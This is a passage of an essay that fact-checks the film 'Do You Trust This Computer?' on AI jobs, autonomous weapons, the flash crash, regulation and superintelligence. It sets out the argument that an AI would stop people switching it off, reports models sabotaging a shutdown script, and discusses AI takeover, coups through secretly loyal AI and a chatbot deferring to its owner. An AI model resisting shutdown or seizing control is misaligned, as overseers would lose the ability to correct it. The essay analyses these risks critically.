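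The pattern looks like what one would expect if AI were the cause. Employers mostly stopped hiring young people rather than firing them, and the falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do those tasks. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before many people used generative AI, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

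Findings from other countries are mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites research that found similar effects on hiring in Britain. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI, but it found no clear fall in total employment. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

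AI is probably making it harder for some graduates to start their careers, though it is unclear how much of the gap is due to AI. The effect is far smaller than the mass unemployment that Barrat and Jerry Kaplan predict in the film.

### Autonomous weapons

Russell says that autonomous weapons keep him awake at night. He calls them "by their nature weapons of mass destruction" because they don't need a person to operate each one. An army with a thousand rifles needs a thousand soldiers, and a remotely piloted drone needs a pilot. If weapons find their own targets, one person with a program can launch ten or ten thousand, limited only by how many that person can get and move into place.

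This is a good argument about small, cheap weapons made to kill people, but "by their nature" goes too far. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and nobody thinks of them as weapons of mass destruction. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, also objected in 2017 that defenders would find ways to stop swarms of small drones, as they have with other weapons.

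The war in Ukraine has made Russell's argument more convincing. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, so cheap flying weapons already exist in huge numbers. Most have a human pilot, but once the pilot has chosen a target, some can follow it by themselves for the last part of the flight, even if the radio link is jammed. Having the drone choose the target as well would be a fairly small technical step, much as Russell says in the film.

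In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter with a related argument at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories warned that autonomous weapons were feasible within years, not decades, and that an arms race would make them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. They asked for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, not on all military AI. Russell says in the film that 6,000 people signed the letter, and that high-ranking officials then started visiting him to emphasise the importance of American military dominance.

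Gourley presents the American position as an unconditional promise not to build fully autonomous attack vehicles. The Pentagon's written policy, which dates from 2012, required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not ban such vehicles. Gourley also describes a $500 AI beating the best human pilots. That program won in a flight simulator, and its best-known opponent was a retired Air Force colonel.

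Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, but the talks require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but none was in force in late 2026.

The film missed the controversy over Google's work on Project Maven, though its speakers discuss the company at length. The Pentagon had started the project in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with AI. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war, which The New York Times published on 4 April 2018, the day before the premiere. That June, Google decided not to renew the contract, and the data company Palantir later became Maven's main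 supplier.

Maven has since grown into a system that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

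Maven suggests targets and people approve them, so it is not an autonomous weapon in Russell's sense. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, whose AI model the system reportedly used, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision. Human approval matters legally and morally, but it matters less the faster people have to decide. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. Several teams can share the work, but a person who has little time to check a target may approve whatever the software proposes. A treaty that banned only weapons without a human in charge would not deal with this problem.

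### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. In the film, Kaplan says "a trillion dollars in value was lost" in minutes, and Wisz, who runs a financial technology company, explains that algorithms kept responding to one another. Wisz calls this the type of "AI run amok that scares people".

In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, wrote that an investment firm had set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices in a nervous market. It used a program that kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then quickly sold them to each other. That raised the volume, so the program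 sold faster.

At the worst point these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Other buyers had mostly withdrawn. The exchange then automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and a few traded for a penny.

Wisz's explanation is therefore largely right about how the crash spread, but it leaves out the human decision that began it. Calling the selling program "AI" is also a stretch, since it followed one simple rule and learned nothing. That same afternoon, the market recovered most of the trillion dollars Kaplan cites. Nolan says no regulator can adapt quickly enough to prevent disasters like this, but within about five weeks the SEC had approved automatic trading pauses for shares of large companies when their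 prices moved too sharply.

Investigators could reconstruct the crash almost second by second, so it is a poor example of a system nobody understands. Kosinski gives a better example, neural networks, which he says even their creators do not fully understand because they have "millions of elements". His claim has held up well, as the largest networks now have hundreds of billions of adjustable connections or more, and researchers can explain only parts of what happens inside them.

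### Ferrucci's forecast

Ferrucci, who built Watson, predicts that "in three to five years" a computer will be able to learn by itself how to understand, much as the human mind does. If he said this in 2016 or 2017, he meant between 2019 and 2022. OpenAI released GPT-3, the first language model to impress a wide audience, in 2020, and ChatGPT in November 2022.

The timing was good, but Ferrucci seems to have thought the method inadequate. He complains in the film that most language AI does not build logical models of the world and only looks at "how the words appear in the context of other words." Language models start in much this way, by learning to predict the next piece of text in enormous amounts of writing. Predicting text well turned out to require a good deal of knowledge about what the text describes.

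By any practical test Ferrucci was roughly right, though people still argue about whether what the models do is understanding. They learn from far more text than any person could read, and they can fail at things people find easy. But by 2026 they could write large programs and prove new theorems, which is hard to explain as just knowing which words go together.

### "Almost no regulations"

The film's closing card was fair in April 2018 if it meant laws written specifically for AI, but less fair if it also meant laws that already applied to AI companies. Kaplan says in the film that there is "no legal requirement" for how companies use personal data, but Britain had a data protection law, and the ICO used it to fine Facebook £500,000 over the Cambridge Analytica affair. The EU's stricter data law, the GDPR, took effect seven weeks after the premiere.

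By late 2026 the card was out of date. The main laws specifically about AI were:

- **European Union:** The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans some uses outright, including most software that reads emotions in schools and workplaces, which is close to what Rana el Kaliouby shows a class of first graders in the film. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025.
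- **South Korea:** A general AI law took effect in January 2026, with extra duties for uses that could seriously affect people's lives or safety.
- **China:** Rules for public chatbots and other generative AI have applied since August 2023.
- **United States:** Most new rules have come from the states. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

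The EU has also restricted the micro-targeting that worried Paine. Since October 2025, political advertisers there have needed people's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting, and they may not profile people by political opinion at all.

Many of the AI Act's most demanding rules, which cover high-risk uses such as hiring, do not yet apply. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Act also exempts military AI, so it does not cover autonomous weapons, which Paine called the film's biggest concern.

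## Superintelligence and the "immortal dictator"

Few of the film's claims about superintelligence have been tested, because nobody has built one. The speakers raise two fears. One is loss of control, in which an AI pursues its own goals and people cannot stop it. The other is concentration of power, in which a few people use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Reel four is mostly about loss of control, whereas Musk's "immortal dictator" remark starts with concentration of power and ends with an AI in charge.

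### The case for loss of control

Russell asks viewers to imagine giving a machine "some objective, like curing cancer", then discovering that its method conflicts with other things they care about. Paine moves on before Russell gives an example. Russell supplied one in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where a machine that has not been told to use only volunteers gives everyone tumours so that it can test many treatments at once.

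Musk adds that such a machine would not have to be evil. He compares it to people building a road, who don't hate ants but will destroy an anthill that is in the way ("goodbye anthill"). Hawking had made nearly the same comparison in 2015, with a hydroelectric project instead of a road.

The film barely explains why people couldn't just switch the machine off. Gourley says only that it is hard to imagine unplugging a system spread across the planet. Russell's usual answer, which Paine doesn't include, is that a machine can't cure cancer if it is off. A capable enough machine would therefore have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if nobody had given it a wish to survive. With that step added, the argument is:

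1. People give a powerful AI a goal that leaves out some of what they care about.
2. The AI finds a way to reach the goal that damages those things.
3. It works out that people will try to stop it, and that it would then fail.
4. It is capable enough to prevent them.

The ant analogy is inexact because people design AI, whereas ants don't design road builders. But engineers don't write goals into a neural network. They train it until its behaviour looks right, and they can't yet reliably check what goals it has learned.

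There is some disputed evidence about step 3. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a script meant to shut them down before they finished a task. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the sabotage stopped when they told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, which suggests confusion about instructions more than a drive to survive. Step 4 concerns machines that don't exist yet.

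### Rutherford, Szilard and "five years"

Tegmark raises the objection that all this might be decades away, and Russell answers with a story. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the best-known nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. (The dialogue list has "moonshot", but Rutherford's word was "moonshine", meaning nonsense.) Leo Szilard read this the next morning, got annoyed, and within months had figured out how a nuclear chain reaction could work.

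Russell leaves out that Szilard didn't know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin didn't split uranium until December 1938, and the first reactor didn't run until December 1942. Rutherford was badly wrong, but a working reactor still took nine years. Experts have made the opposite mistake about AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Russell uses the story only as a reason to distrust confident experts and start on safety early. It is a good reason to do both, but it doesn't help predict when superintelligence will arrive.

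Musk says "We have five years," and then that digital superintelligence will happen "in my lifetime. One hundred percent." He could mean that it would arrive within five years, or that people had five years to prepare. Paine puts the line right after Tegmark's argument for starting safety work now, which suggests the second reading. But Paine interviewed them separately, so the connection may come from his editing.

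Musk's five-year forecast of superintelligence was wrong. The five years ended in 2021 or 2022 if he was speaking in 2016 or 2017, and in April 2023 if counted from the premiere. Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Musk suggest that the forecast did match what he was writing and reading in private. In February 2016 he guessed that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

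In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, wrote to Musk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. He thought there would be enough computing power for a real chance of AGI in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four. He also expected AI to prove a long-standing theorem, win programming competitions consistently and hold convincing conversations within three years. AI has since done all three, but years later than he expected. He thought robotics would also be "completely solved" within three years, but it still isn't.

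Musk has repeatedly changed his prediction of when AI will surpass humans. In 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and in April 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In court in 2026 he said this could happen as soon as the following year (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

By late 2026 AI was better than any human at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but it was not yet superintelligence because it did not surpass humans at almost every mental task. "In my lifetime" looks far more plausible than it did in 2018, though nobody could have justified "one hundred percent". The other reading of "five years" has held up better, since five years after the premiere GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to hurry.

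### DeepMind and Google's servers

Musk also claims that DeepMind's AI has "administrator-level access to Google's servers" so that it can save energy. He says "a little software update" would let it take over the whole Google system and look at everyone's data.

DeepMind's own accounts describe something much narrower. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from sensor readings, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict how efficiently a building would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out actions that would break operating limits. The system recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers, and at this stage people carried out the recommendations.

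*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described the later system, which did have direct control. The AI read thousands of sensors every five minutes and sent instructions straight to the cooling system. A local control system checked each instruction against its own safety rules, and operators could take over at any time. Gamble and Gao published this in August 2018, but their performance graph begins in September 2017, so an AI was already running some of Google's cooling when the film came out.

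Musk was therefore right that DeepMind's AI was used in the data centres, and he may have been ahead of the public news that it had direct control. But controlling a building's chillers is very different from having administrator access to the computers inside it. DeepMind's two descriptions of the system don't mention access to servers or users' data. DeepMind had good reason to sound reassuring, but Musk offers no evidence for his larger claim. If a software update could give an AI that much power, the people to worry about would be those at Google who could install it.

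### Who is the dictator?

Musk's most quoted remark begins as an argument for spreading AI widely. According to the dialogue list from The Film Collaborative, he says the least scary future he can think of is one with at least "democratized AI", because if "one company or small group of people" developed "god-like digital super intelligence", they could take over the world. He adds, "At least when there's an evil dictator, that human is going to die." An AI would not die, he says, so it would be "an immortal dictator from which we could never escape."

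Musk's warning begins with a small group of people using AI to take over the world, but in its second half the AI is the dictator. He doesn't explain what happened to the group.

Journalists filled the gap in different ways. Ducharme wrote in Fortune that whoever develops the superintelligence could become the immortal dictator. GeekWire described an evil computer taking control and added a reference to Adolf Hitler, whom Musk doesn't name in this passage. UK Tech News described an AI built by authoritarian governments that outlives their leaders and continues the oppression, although Musk had talked about a company or small group. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quoted him at greater length but left out "democratized AI", and described the dictator as a network of millions of computers.

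UK Tech News strayed furthest from Musk's words but came closest to a version that makes sense. If a small group seizes power with an AI that obeys them, and the AI goes on enforcing their rule after they die, both halves of the remark can be true. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence is coming.
2. Whoever has it first can take over the world.
3. A human dictator at least dies.
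4. An AI does not.
5. So its rule could be permanent.

### Can the first to build it take over the world?

The second premise is close to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) Musk recommended in the tweet where he compared AI with nuclear weapons. Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it dominate the world completely. It could then form a "singleton", a single decision-making power with no superior or rival. A singleton need not be a dictatorship, since a democratic world government would also be one.

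Whether one company could take over depends largely on how fast AI improves as it nears superintelligence. If an AI can do AI research, a lead of a few months could grow quickly because each version helps to build the next. If progress is slower, or new ideas leak, rivals catch up. Several companies had models of similar ability in 2026, which makes an easy takeover by any one of them less likely but doesn't rule out one pulling ahead later. A company would also need factories, weapons and people or robots to act for it, and governments would probably intervene.

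*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two co-authors, describes an easier route, in which a small group seizes one country. Anyone who wants to do this today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can stop the coup if enough of them refuse to help. If AI does their work, that check disappears. The paper's main concerns are AI workforces loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. None of this requires an AI that can outwit all of humanity, so it seems a more realistic danger than the one in the film. A coup in one country would still leave the rest of the world outside the dictator's control, at least at first.

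### Does it help that dictators die?

A dictator's death helps less than Musk implies. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, who study authoritarian politics, looked at the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived the death in 92% of cases. North Korea's regime has survived two such deaths.

But a regime can become much less brutal without losing power. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan noted that the Soviet Union became milder after Stalin died, and China after Mao. The Communist Party stayed in power in both countries, but the new leaders didn't want to go on as before. Caplan thought totalitarian states were weakest at such handovers, and when their people could see freer and richer countries abroad. A world government would leave no other countries to see, and technology that extended a leader's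 life could prevent handovers. His personal guess was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

Musk's comparison identifies an important difference between a human dictator and an AI. A dictator's death rarely ends the dictatorship, but the successor may want something different. With an AI that never needed a successor, there would be no such chance for change.

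### Could an AI rule forever?

People can copy a program exactly and move it to new hardware, so it can outlast any computer it runs on. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how this might allow lock-in, in which a state of the world, such as one regime's rule, becomes almost impossible to change.

Human institutions drift because each generation understands the founders differently. An institution run by AIs could store the original AI in many places, with error correction to repair damaged copies, and restart it to consult it on hard questions. The institution could also test every new AI against the old one before giving the new one any power. Finnveden and his co-authors concluded that such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps far longer, if the world's main powers agreed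 to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

The argument is about what would be technically possible after someone had already won, and it gives little evidence of how likely anyone is to win. It also depends on people being able to make an AI pursue the aims they choose. If they can't, would-be dictators would lose control of the AI along with everyone else, and any aims that became permanent would be ones nobody chose.

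Musk's remark is a surprisingly good warning about what could follow a takeover. Its weakest part is the second premise, the takeover itself, which he asserts without argument.

### "Democratized AI"

Musk's first remedy is to spread AI widely enough that nobody can use it to rule everyone else. This makes some sense as a safeguard against concentration of power, but it does little about loss of control, because if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, giving one to everybody creates more machines that nobody can control.

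DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had raised a similar objection with Musk in January 2016. He wrote that publishing AI openly was "actually very dangerous" and no panacea, according to *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, Digitpatrox's repost of an article from The Verge. A powerful model that anyone can download is also available to terrorists, and its makers can't take it back. Openness may also speed up the race, since developers who share their methods have smaller leads over competitors and less time to spend on safety. A free copy of a model is also much less useful to someone who can't afford the data centre needed to run it.

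Supporters of openness reply that secrecy is also dangerous. They argue that outsiders can find faults in a published model that its owner would miss or hide, and that secrecy could leave one company with the only powerful AI, which is exactly what Musk fears. Davidson and his co-authors suggested a compromise in which several independent bodies would have access to the strongest systems and check them for secret loyalties, but not everyone could download them.

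OpenAI's founders never fully believed in openness. In January 2016 Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup".

### Merging with AI

The second remedy is to join the machines, though Musk adds that he could be wrong and is open to better ideas. Zilis supports it by arguing that people put out information too slowly.

A faster connection would help with that, but it wouldn't make the person any better at thinking. If the AI is far more capable, the person slows the system down, which gives anyone in a hurry a reason to leave them out. An implant also wouldn't change the AI's goals, and it could make things worse by giving a hostile AI, or whichever company controls the implants, access to people's brains. The best reply is that better tools for understanding and directing AI could help people supervise it while it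 is still only somewhat more capable than they are, though a screen may be enough for much of that.

Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, learned to move a cursor and play chess by thinking, although most of the implant's threads slipped out of place within weeks and the company had to adjust its software. In January 2026 Neuralink reported having 21 people in its trials. The implant is valuable for people who can't use their hands, but nobody in the trials has merged with an AI in Musk's sense. If AI does overtake every human in 2027, implants won't reach the rest of the world in time.

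### The "AGI dictatorship" emails

Musk was in an argument about an AI dictatorship around the time of his interview. In 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a company that could raise billions, and began negotiating over who would run it. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He proposed a board that would grow to perhaps 16 people, on which he would have 25% of the influence.

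Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, doubted that this would happen. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said OpenAI's aim was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against Musk, but *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection taken from the court case, has the same words.

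At the trial, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled the founders asking Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) quoted Altman's recollection of Musk's answer, "maybe I should pass it to my children." Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from nearly nine years earlier. If his memory is accurate, though, Musk had considered the kind of succession that can keep a dictatorship going after the dictator dies.

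Musk's fear of DeepMind was just as personal. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a 2016 email in which he said the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". On 16 February 2018, seven weeks before the premiere, Zilis wrote to him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk suggested talking by phone and doubted that he could slow Hassabis down "in a meaningful way". Hassabis had a different view of the technology, and Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) described him as more focused on curing disease and making scientific discoveries. Beatrice Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reports that he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026.

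Viewers in 2018 could not have known that two of the people on screen had been discussing how to slow down a competitor that one of them then singled out in the film. This is a good reason to check Musk's claims about DeepMind's servers, for which he offers only his word. It doesn't refute the dictator argument, which anyone can test without trusting him. If anything, the emails make the worry about concentrated power more credible, because several people trying to build AGI privately feared what one another would do with it.

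### The trial and xAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its founding as a non-profit. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and two of Paine's other interviewees testified.

Russell was Musk's only expert witness on AI, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*, and Musk's side paid him $5,000 an hour. He told the court that the first company to reach AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, and that the "winner take all" race was itself a threat to humanity. His testimony supports Musk's second premise, but it applies to every company in the race, including Musk's.

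Zilis, who now has four children with Musk, said that her allegiance as an OpenAI board member from 2020 to 2023 had been to "the best outcome of AI for humanity". The jury also heard about a 2018 message in which she asked Musk whether to stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing" after he left its board, and he said yes.

Musk testified that he had "extreme concerns" about AI and had wanted a counterweight to Google. He also retold an old story about a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humans first. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept the question of whether AI is dangerous out of the trial, but she suggested to the lawyers that many people might not want "to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands", Axios reported.

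On 18 May the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that the judge dismissed the case and Musk promised to appeal. The verdict was about the deadline for suing, so it didn't settle which founder had been right to fear the other.

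By then Musk had been running a competitor for three years. He founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter from Tegmark's institute calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He has since merged xAI with SpaceX. In 2023 he said he would have preferred a pause but didn't think one was realistic, so he would try to build a safe AI himself. He hoped that an AI devoted to curiosity and truth would find humanity too interesting to destroy. That depends on what a superintelligence would happen to value, and its interest might not protect humanity, since people find ants interesting but still kill them.

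xAI has published some of its older models, which fits "democratized AI" up to a point. But in July 2025 users noticed that its new chatbot, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said it had fixed this. Nobody needed a superintelligence to produce a small example of an AI that deferred to its owner.
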